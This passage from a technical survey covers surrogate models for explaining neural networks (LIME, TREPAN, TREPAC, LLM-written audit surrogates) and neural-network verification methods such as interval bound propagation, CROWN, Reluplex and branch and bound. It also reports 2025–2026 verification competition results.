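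LIME did help people notice bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted local surrogates to increasingly complex networks on five data sets. The fidelity of linear surrogates fell quickly as the networks became more complex, and that of ordinary decision trees levelled off or dropped once the network had two or three layers. Neural decision trees matched the networks much more closely, but they are harder to read than the surrogates they would replace.

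### When the queries don't resemble real data

The main objection to all these methods is that a model may behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones. TREPAN's lower fidelity on telephone faults was an early case. LIME has the same problem because it queries the model on texts with words removed, which are unlike normal texts. A surrogate can closely match the model's answers to such inputs and still mislead people about how the model treats real cases.

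One remedy is to make the artificial inputs more realistic. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), Krishnan and colleagues generated examples with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and selects candidates, and filtered out the outliers before growing a tree. Bastani and colleagues use their mixture for the same purpose, though they list more expressive input distributions as future work. For LIME, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes variants that change the sampling, including one that discards anomalous samples.

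The other remedy, which TREPAN already allowed, is to query the model on unlabelled real cases. This avoids impossible combinations altogether, but few real cases may reach a deep node.

The better remedy depends on the purpose. Inputs as close as possible to everyday ones are best for predicting the model's everyday behaviour, but an auditor looking for hidden faults may need the unusual inputs that a realistic sampler leaves out.

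### Should a readable model replace the network?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to relying on surrogates at all when decisions have serious consequences, and more realistic queries don't answer that objection. Nobody would need the original model if a surrogate matched it perfectly. An imperfect surrogate gives some wrong explanations, a tenth of them if it agrees with the original 90% of the time, and the user can't tell which ones are wrong.

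Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different features. Suppose a model predicts whether a person will be arrested again from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate that uses race could match many of the model's predictions, although the model never uses race. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race because its own linear surrogate did.

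Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start, and finds that on structured data with meaningful features this often reduces accuracy little or not at all. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Confalonieri and colleagues argue, as Craven and Shavlik did, that a tree extracted from a network can be better than one learned directly from the data. TREPAN's trees were 86.0% accurate on heart disease, compared with 82.0% for C4.5, and 82.4% accurate on loans, compared with 80.5%. They were also simpler by a measure based on the number of leaves and branches.

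This evidence is weaker than it looks. C4.5's 81.97% matches 50 out of 61, so it may come from a different set of patients than the other heart disease figures. C4.5 is also an old algorithm that picks one test at a time, and Rudin objects to comparing old readable models with modern networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers that search for the best possible tree can fit one to a model's answers as easily as to true labels. Running such a solver on both would show whether the network adds anything, but neither Craven nor Confalonieri and colleagues made that comparison.

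A better answer is that many people who need a surrogate can't choose the model. A regulator may have to examine a system that a company already uses, and a hospital may only be able to query a model. For them a surrogate is a summary of the model's predictions, the term Rudin proposes instead of "explanation". Rudin's objection is strong when someone uses a surrogate to justify a decision about one person, but much weaker when an auditor uses one to find suspicious patterns and then checks them on the model itself.

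### How many queries are enough?

Bshouty's efficient query algorithm returns a circuit instead of a tree. Whether an efficient algorithm could return a tree remained open until *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) proved that the task is NP-hard in general. However, an algorithm from 2022 returns a tree in almost polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely.

A guarantee is easier if it applies only after the program has found a good tree. TREPAC, by Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, draws a sample, asks the model to classify it, and grows a tree until at most *k* of the answers disagree. If the program chooses among *N* possible trees, the sample size *m* must satisfy:

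*m* ≥ (1/ε)[ln(*N*(*k* + 1)ε^(1−*k*)/δ) + *k*] + *k*

The tree then has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, on inputs from the distribution that supplied the sample. Ozaki and colleagues assume that some tree matches the model exactly, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption. If no tree comes close, the program fails to reduce the number of disagreements to *k*.

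They tested TREPAC on four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families. Each query was a sentence with a gap, such as "... was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", which the model filled with "he" or "she". With five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations, there are 360 such sentences. For a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence, the required samples were:

| Tests in the tree | No disagreements allowed | Up to 15 allowed |
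|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 546 |

The most common rule in the extracted trees linked "nurse" with "she", in line with earlier findings of gender bias in these models. Most of the samples in the last column are larger than the whole set of 360 sentences, so querying each model on every sentence would have given the exact fidelity. The formula is more useful for larger input spaces, since the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate trees.

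The last row may also be too low. Ozaki and colleagues give the number of trees with *n* tests on 22 features as *n*²². Counting every tree shape, choice of tests and labelling of the leaves gives a far smaller number for three tests but a far larger one for 18, although many of those trees would produce the same classifications as one another. TREPAC also omits TREPAN's extra queries at each node because they would change the distribution on which the guarantee depends.

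Algorithms that look inside the network can do better under narrow conditions. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for turning a network into a tree if the network already implicitly computes a small tree and its internal activations represent the tree's steps linearly. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to networks that process graphs, but its algorithm is efficient only when the graph size and the number of processing rounds are fixed and the tree is shallow.

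### Surrogates and language models in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 a large language model could do the querying itself. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), one examined 32 clinical prediction models, 24 of which contained planted flaws, and wrote a surrogate formula for each. An analyst did the same. The comparison used the log-odds of each model's predicted risk:

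| | Language model's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean R² against the audited model | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Mean absolute difference in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Median number of terms | 128 | 42 |

An R² of 1 is a perfect match. An error of 0.126 in the log-odds would change a patient's true predicted risk of 50% to about 53%. The language model's surrogate had a higher R² for 28 of the 32 models. It did worst on the neural networks, where the mean difference was 0.269, which would change a 50% risk to 57%, and R² fell as low as 0.923.

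These are high figures for surrogates built from queries alone, but the formulas are long. A typical one had 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, so few people could work out a prediction by hand or quickly see what determines it. The language model's formulas were also three times as long as the analyst's, and the extra terms may explain much of the language model's advantage.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate scored 0.9186 for agreement with the network, where 1 is perfect, yet it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did, because the small part of the network's behaviour that it missed included some of what helped the network predict accurately.

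In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured a problem similar to Rudin's worry about right answers for the wrong reasons. They asked when an open language model can stand in for a closed one, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They compared eleven models from four families on their answers and on how much each answer changed when one part of the input was left out. Overall, the models agreed much more on the answers than on which parts of the input mattered.

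The gap narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues compared only questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed when both models were right. Part of the high overall agreement therefore came from both models getting the same questions right, a weakness that Craven's fidelity figures share.

Other researchers apply surrogates directly to language models. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) prompted a language model with many simulated patients and fitted a simpler model to its predictions. The surrogate revealed biases and inaccuracies in the language model's medical knowledge. It covers only one narrow task, just as TREPAC's trees describe only how BERT fills one gap in one kind of sentence.

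Some surrogates replace the original model instead of describing it. VIPER (2018), for example, extracts tree controllers simple enough to verify. The tree in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) gradually replaces a language model that supervises another system. It starts with short, general rules taken from the language model's answers. When a new answer contradicts a rule, the program splits that rule on the first feature that distinguishes the two cases. A rule can decide a case only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. Cases without such a rule go to the language model, whereas TREPAN's trees classify every case themselves.

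## Bound propagation in neural-network verification, 2010 to 2026

While TREPAN's successors kept querying networks, work on proving properties of networks moved into a separate field, neural-network verification. A verifier takes a network and a property, such as "every input in this region is in class C", and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. Most verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates guaranteed limits on the outputs by passing limits on the inputs through the layers. A few rule-extraction methods from around 2000 are intermediate between VIA and neural-network verification.

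### Inverting a network

Rule extraction can start from an output class and find all the inputs that lead to it. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, calls this inversion problem the core of rule extraction and solves it by sending polyhedra, regions with flat faces, backwards through the network. Polyhedra can have sloping faces, so they can follow a sloping class boundary that VIA's boxes can only approximate. Maire reports that the method can make the rules as faithful to the network as the user likes.

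Melnik and Pollack (1999) did something similar for networks whose units are either on or off. Their algorithm describes each class as a set of polyhedra in the input space, even when the network has several hidden layers.

*A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, a 2003 conference paper by Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, cites Thrun and describes an algorithm that grows boxes from single inputs. VIA's search does this too, but the 2003 algorithm chooses each step by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. It sets a target range for every output, such as 0.5 to 1 for the right class and 0 to 0.5 for the others. It then calculates the actual output ranges with Gallant's forward pass, measures how far they are from the targets, and moves the ends of the box to reduce that distance.

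The forward pass takes little computation, but the method produced very large rule sets. For the first of the MONK's problems, it extracted an average of 8,900 rules per network, although only 432 robots are possible. The rules covered 81% of randomly drawn points, most of which correspond to no possible robot. With a finer grid of starting points, the number of rules rose to 47,211 and the coverage hardly changed. In *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation*, Palade, Neagu and Puscasu also combined interval propagation with inversion and tested the combination on a control problem.

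Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published one of the first verifiers in 2010. They replaced the smooth transfer function with a staircase of small boxes that contains it, and gave the result to a general-purpose constraint solver. If the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, the program made the boxes smaller and tried again. Like Thrun, they tested their method on a robot arm, and their networks had only one small hidden layer.

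Later verifiers resemble VIA in several ways, but there is little evidence that it influenced them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 verifiers and lists 144 references, none of them to Thrun. This doesn't rule out a link, because competition reports mostly cite recent tools and benchmarks.

### Interval bound propagation

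The simplest modern method, interval bound propagation, is the forward calculation that Gallant published in 1993. It treats units as independent even when they share inputs, and the resulting errors multiply with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals in place of a tighter method for some of the hidden units in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The shallowest network's output bounds stayed the same to seven decimal places, but in networks with two and three times as many layers, the bounds moved by up to 5.6 and 792 respectively.

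Intervals became useful again when researchers began training networks to suit them. In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues added the interval calculation to training. For each training image, the program lets every pixel vary slightly and calculates a range for each class's output. The worst case puts the right class at its lower limit and the others at their upper limits. The program adjusts the weights to improve this worst case, so the network learns to classify images in a way that loose bounds can confirm.

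This usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues' report includes networks trained by a later method that combines this interval loss with training on attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. A verifier proved for 66.0% of the images that the answer was right and stayed right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the proved share for changes of that size was 35.5%.

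*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, describes results that extend the universal approximation theorem. In principle, a network can have a close imitation whose interval bounds are tight enough for verification. But the imitation is probably exponentially large, so these results don't provide a practical method.

### One linear program for the whole network

Most networks that verifiers handle today use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, instead of the logistic function. A ReLU outputs its net input *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. If the known limits *l* and *u* on *z* have the same sign, the unit is linear between them. Only units with *l* < 0 < *u* cause difficulty, because the graph bends between the limits.

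A linear relaxation encloses the bent graph in a triangle. For the activation *h*, the triangle's three sides are:

*h* ≥ 0
*h* ≥ *z*
*h* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

All three are linear, so one linear program can contain the constraints of every layer. VIA uses a separate program for each weight layer and passes only intervals between them. The single program preserves the relationship between two hidden units that depend on the same input, all the way to the output.

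If the lowest output in this program is above the threshold, the property is true, because the triangles contain every input-output pair the real units can produce. Otherwise, the property may be true or false. The program has at least one variable for every unit, so it is slow to solve for large networks, and the verifier may need to solve many similar programs to find the limits *l* and *u*.

### CROWN and DeepPoly: carrying lines back to the input

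CROWN, published by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2018, gets linear bounds without a linear-programming solver. DeepPoly, by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues (2019), makes nearly the same calculation for ReLU networks. To find a lower bound on an output, CROWN works as follows:

1. Find limits on each hidden unit's net input.
2. Within those limits, choose one line below the transfer function and one above it.
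3. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. Replace each activation by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
4. The result is linear in the activations of the layer before. Repeat step 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the lowest value of this expression in the input box, using the lower end of each interval where the coefficient is positive and the upper end where it is negative.

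Network B, the example that VIA could not prove without slicing, now needs only one pass. Its four hidden units all compute σ(*z*) with *z* = 4*x* − 2, and the net input to its output unit is 4(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄) + 1. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *z* goes from −2 to 2, and σ(*z*) stays within 0.041 of the line 0.5 + 0.1904*z*.

Shifting this line down and up by 0.041 gives the two lines for step 2. In step 3, *h*₁ and *h*₂ get the lower line, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ the upper one:

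4[2(0.5 + 0.1904*z* − 0.041) − 2(0.5 + 0.1904*z* + 0.041)] + 1 = 1 − 16 × 0.041 = 0.344

The terms in *z* cancel, so the output's net input is at least 0.344 for every *x*, which proves that every input is in class 1. Unlike intervals, the lines account for all four hidden units rising together.

Some other lines give tighter bounds. The line 0.5 + 0.2*z* stays within 0.032 of the curve, which raises the bound to 0.488. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. It treats the slope of each ReLU's lower line as an adjustable number α between 0 and 1 and improves these slopes by gradient ascent. Every choice of α in this range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

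### The limit of relaxing each unit separately

Better slopes can't make up for everything the relaxation leaves out. Network C, a ReLU counterpart of network B, has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two identical hidden units *h*₁ = *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*), and an output net input of *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.25. The two activations cancel, so the output is always 0.25.

| Method | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
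| Intervals | −0.75 |
| CROWN, with a slope of 0 or 1 for the lower line | −0.75 |
| α-CROWN, with the best slope, 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Linear program with both triangles | −0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.25 |

At *x* = 0, each triangle allows any activation between 0 and 0.5. The linear program can therefore set *h*₁ to 0 and *h*₂ to 0.5, although the units are identical. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between the given limits, so no convex method that uses these limits and relaxes the two units separately can do better than −0.25.

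Hadi Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 2019 paper on the "convex relaxation barrier". They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the relaxed problem exactly for networks that classify digits and small photographs. The exact solutions were not much better than the bounds from faster methods, and a large gap remained between what the verifiers could prove and what attacks could disprove. They concluded that better solvers for the same relaxation would not close the gap.

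There are two main ways past the barrier. One is to add cutting planes, which are constraints that involve several units. In network C, the single constraint *h*₁ = *h*₂ raises the bound to 0.25. The other is to split the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 0, both units equal *x*, and if *x* is at most 0, both are 0. The relaxation is exact in each case, so two cases are enough.

Results from the 2026 competition give a rough measure of how much these additions help. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries only CROWN and α-CROWN. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses splitting and cutting planes. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Over the whole main track, the totals were 544 and 1,982.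 However, SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor (GPU), and the organisers or proposers had removed from some benchmarks properties that CROWN can prove.

### Reluplex and the cost of exact answers

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, can in principle decide whether a ReLU network satisfies any property expressed as linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. It extends the simplex algorithm, which VIA also used. At first it treats each unit's net input and activation as independent variables. Once the linear constraints hold, it looks for a unit whose activation is not the ReLU of its net input and changes one of the two values to match the other. If the same unit repeatedly needs correcting, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.

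With *n* uncertain units, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is inherently hard, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but they showed that finding one is hard by turning an arbitrary 3-SAT problem (Boolean satisfiability in which every "or" clause has three conditions) into a question about a ReLU network.

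One such translation gives each variable an input between 0 and 1. The clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*" becomes the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The first output, *y*₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause units' outputs, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds.

The network also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. For each variable *x*, two more units compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between. The second output, *y*₂, is the sum of these differences. An input with *y*₁ ≥ 1 and *y*₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for answering every question about ReLU networks would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

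The competition includes 100 networks built on the same plan, with up to 100 variables, to check verifiers against known answers. Four of the 2026 entrants solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical questions are much easier.

Verifiers have become faster since 2017 on ACAS Xu, the problem used to test Reluplex. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise pilots how to turn. The properties to verify are if-then rules about the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Reluplex's running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

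### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with exact case-splitting. The verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole region. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region along an input, or splits an uncertain ReLU into on and off cases, and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved them all, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

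Thrun's splitting search also splits regions that VIA can't prove, but only along the inputs. Splitting on a hidden unit can be much more efficient when there are many inputs. An image may have thousands of colour values, so halving the range of one changes little, while fixing the state of one hidden unit removes its triangle from the calculation.

A condition such as "this unit is on" means that its net input *z* is at least 0. β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound without a linear program. For any number β ≥ 0, and any input that meets the condition:

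*f* ≥ *f* − β*z*

A lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore also a lower bound on the output *f* in this case. Suppose *f* is *x* + 0.5, *z* is *x*, and *x* lies between −1 and 1. Without the condition, the bound is −0.5. With β = 1, the right-hand side is always 0.5, which is the minimum of *f* when *x* is at least 0.

α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α and the multipliers β together. Since the work consists mostly of matrix multiplication, a GPU can handle thousands of cases at once. The verifier also learns from cases it has already ruled out: if one combination of unit states is impossible, a cutting plane can exclude it everywhere else. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a solver that represents the state of each uncertain ReLU by a variable equal to 0 or 1.

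### Using the output condition to tighten earlier layers

CROWN starts from the output but uses the condition being tested only at the end, when it compares the bound with the threshold. VIA assumes that the property is false and uses this to narrow the intervals in every layer. This is enough to prove the property for network C, which the triangle relaxation cannot do.

Assume the output of network C is at most 0, so that *h*₂ is at least *h*₁ + 0.25. Both activations lie between 0 and 1, so *h*₁ is at most 0.75 and *h*₂ is at least 0.25. *x* therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and so do both activations. Applying the assumption again gives *h*₁ ≤ 0.5 and *h*₂ ≥ 0.5, which leaves only *x* = 0.5. Both activations are then 0.5, which contradicts the assumption.

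The same assumption also works with the triangles. They allow *h*₂ to exceed *h*₁ by 0.25 only if *x* is between −0.5 and 0.5. Recalculating the triangles for this shorter range leaves only *x* = 0, where both activations are 0, so the property is proved without splitting.

INVPROP, by Suhas Kotha and colleagues (2023), brought this backward reasoning to fast bound propagation. It bounds the preimage of an output condition, meaning the set of inputs that satisfy it. Suppose the condition is *f* ≤ 0 and the aim is an upper limit on the input *x*₁. For any γ ≥ 0, every input that meets the condition satisfies:

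*x*₁ ≤ *x*₁ − γ*f*

An upper bound on the right-hand side therefore limits *x*₁. For example, if *f* = 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 3 and both inputs are between 0 and 1, setting γ to 0.25 makes the right-hand side 0.75 − *x*₂, so *x*₁ can't exceed 0.75. VIA gets the same limit from a linear program. Linear programming theory guarantees that, for a single weight layer, the best multipliers always give the same limit as the program. INVPROP applies the idea to linear bounds that run through many layers.

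Two competition verifiers use related ideas. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a region already proved and tightens the bounds on hidden units. On one control problem, it more than halved both the problem size and the running time. The other verifier, CORA, repeatedly narrows an enclosure of the unsafe inputs. As in VIA, the proof ends when the enclosure becomes empty, because no counterexample can then exist.

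### VIA compared with modern verifiers

| | VIA | CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information passed between layers | an interval for each unit | linear bounds in terms of earlier layers | linear bounds with adjustable slopes |
| Units in the same layer | linked through shared inputs within one weight layer | linked through the network's inputs | linked through the network's inputs and cutting planes |
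| Use of the output condition | narrows intervals in every layer | final comparison only | can also tighten hidden bounds |
| After a failed proof | a separate rule search may split the inputs | no answer | splits inputs or hidden units |
| Main calculation | two linear programs per unit and weight layer | matrix multiplication | matrix multiplication on many cases at once |

Neither VIA nor a single pass of linear bounds is always stronger, since the linear bounds verify network B but not C, and VIA verifies C but not B.

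Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a method that is much faster than VIA. It computes bounds for thousands of cases in one GPU operation, whereas each round of VIA solves many linear programs one after another.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition gives each verifier the same networks, properties and time limits. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

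The difficulty of a question depends only partly on the size of the network:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
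| Traffic signs, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

Most of the image questions concern local robustness, which means that the class must stay the same when the pixels of one image change slightly. Such a proof covers a tiny box around the image. The questions about aircraft parts are closer to what Thrun wanted to prove. Some are if-then rules, which require the predicted remaining life to be in a certain range whenever the sensor readings are in theirs. Others require the prediction to move in the right direction as a reading changes.

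Networks trained to be robust can still be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, and 2,994 remained unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 questions about these networks, including many of the hardest, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but CROWN needed almost 27 gigabytes to run. Dividing the work between two GPUs cut this to 13.5 gigabytes each. In deeper networks, dividing the work this way loosened the bounds, while dividing only the weights left them unchanged but saved less memory.

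### Unchecked proofs and rounding errors

A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. On the vision-transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while no other entrant managed more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most questions with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

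SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs instead of constructing a proof. It then searches near those with the most extreme outputs and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox reported 115 properties as true without a penalty, but the organisers penalised two of its answers about networks that generate images.

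Rounding causes subtler problems. A proof usually treats numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding gives 1. If an output is very close to the threshold, the network may therefore behave differently from its mathematical description.

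Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break the conditions by a small amount. One verifier could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside its region, and both answers would be correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly. If its output meets them only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result can't disprove another verifier's claim. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is proofs that another program can check.

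### Transformers and the gap to large language models

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Their attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. If *x* is at least *l*ₓ and *y* is at least *l*ᵧ, then (*x* − *l*ₓ)(*y* − *l*ᵧ) can't be negative, which gives a linear lower bound:

*xy* ≥ *l*ₓ*y* + *l*ᵧ*x* − *l*ₓ*l*ᵧ

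Similar bounds exist for the other operations, but each adds some slack, which grows from layer to layer. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their proposers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. Work on tighter bounds continues, for example in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

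The competition includes questions about language, but only about small classifiers. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier must prove that every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same class. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs do not cover how the language model produces the numbers, and a counterexample may not match any real sentence.

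For a large language model, even the region to check is hard to define. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that only queries the model may have to try them all, as in Angluin's search for a single string. A verifier that looks inside the model can avoid this only if it can describe many texts at once as a region and pass that region through the layers.

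Current verifiers can't yet pass one region through a whole language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied a verifier to GPT-2 but had to construct a new region at each layer. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, fewer than the VGG-16 classifier for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties.

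## Checking extracted descriptions against the network by proof

For each leaf of a TREPAN tree, a verifier can try to prove that the network assigns every input reaching that leaf to the leaf's class. Thrun suggested fitting a decision tree to the network's training data and testing the tree's rules with VIA. Craven pointed out that VIA could answer a learner's subset queries. Later researchers combined learning and proof in several ways, mostly with other kinds of description and newer verifiers.

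### Learn, prove, refine

Put together, the two suggestions give this procedure:

1. Grow a tree from the network's answers, as TREPAN does. (A tree fitted to the true labels, as in Thrun's suggestion, would also propose rules that hold for the data but not for the network.)
2. Turn each leaf into a rule. The tests on the path to the leaf are the conditions, and the leaf's class is the conclusion.
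3. Try to prove each rule with VIA or a modern verifier, and search its region for counterexamples.
4. If the proof succeeds, mark the leaf as proved.
5. If the search finds a counterexample, add it to the data and split the leaf.
6. If neither happens within the time limit, divide the region and try again, or mark the leaf as unproved.

TREPAN's m-of-n tests fit into this scheme because, when the features are true-or-false, VIA can use both passing and failing a test as linear constraints. A threshold on a real-valued feature inside an m-of-n test isn't linear, so the program would have to check several cases.

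Take the network without hidden units that outputs class 1 when 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 3 is above zero, and a tree for it with five leaves:

| Leaf | Tree's class | Result | Share of the input square |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ < 0.25, *x*₂ < 0.5 | 0 | proved | 12.5% |
| *x*₁ < 0.25, *x*₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1 | false at (0, 0.5) | 12.5% |
| *x*₁ ≥ 0.25, *x*₂ ≥ 0.6 | 1 | proved | 30% |
| *x*₁ ≥ 0.8, *x*₂ < 0.6 | 1 | proved | 12% |
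| 0.25 ≤ *x*₁ < 0.8, *x*₂ < 0.6 | 1 | false at (0.25, 0) | 33% |

If all inputs are equally likely, the tree's fidelity is 84.4%. The proofs show that the tree agrees with the network everywhere on 54.5% of the square, so all their disagreements lie in the other two leaves.

A counterexample refutes the claim that a leaf agrees with the network on all its inputs, but the leaf may still be useful. The second leaf in the table agrees with the network on 75% of its inputs, and someone who wants a short tree may keep it. Counterexamples are poor training data because one more input among TREPAN's 10,000 hardly changes the choice of a test, and a solver often returns an extreme input from the corner of a region. It is safer to use counterexamples to decide which leaves to split, and to measure fidelity on separate real cases.

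"Not proved" means only that the verifier reached no conclusion, as happened when VIA tested the true rule about network B. The samples support an unproved leaf as much as they did before. If the program can prove the rule for each slice separately, the tree can show the leaf undivided, so a hard proof doesn't have to make the tree longer.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built a similar loop without the proof. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each one. Their program describes the network with a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has a limited number of states. The automaton accepts or rejects a sequence according to the state it ends in.

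The program uses L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which makes both membership and equivalence queries. Random tests in place of the equivalence queries may take a long time to reveal a rare disagreement, so Weiss and colleagues group the network's states into regions, which gives a second, rough automaton. The program explores both automata together and, when they conflict, runs the network on the sequences involved. If L*'s automaton disagrees with the network on a sequence, that sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and the program splits a region.

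Every counterexample is real, because the program has checked it on the network. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that they match the network, since both can be wrong about the same sequences. In one experiment, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

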